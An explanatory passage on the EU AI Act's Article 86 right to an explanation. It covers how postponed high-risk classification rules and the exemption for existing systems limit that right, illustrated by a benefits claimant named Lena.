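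It is uncertain whether people can use Article 86 yet. The postponement covers parts of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that other duties for high-risk systems remain on schedule. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. Someone who demanded an explanation today could expect the organization to reply that it has no high-risk system yet. The article also covers only the listed uses, such as credit and benefits, so a patient could not rely on it merely because a radiologist had used AI built into a medical device.

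The Act will also exempt systems already in use before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model outside these rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

Lena can already demand her record and have the income corrected. It may be 2030 before the AI Act requires the public authority to give her caseworker the training and power to overrule the software.
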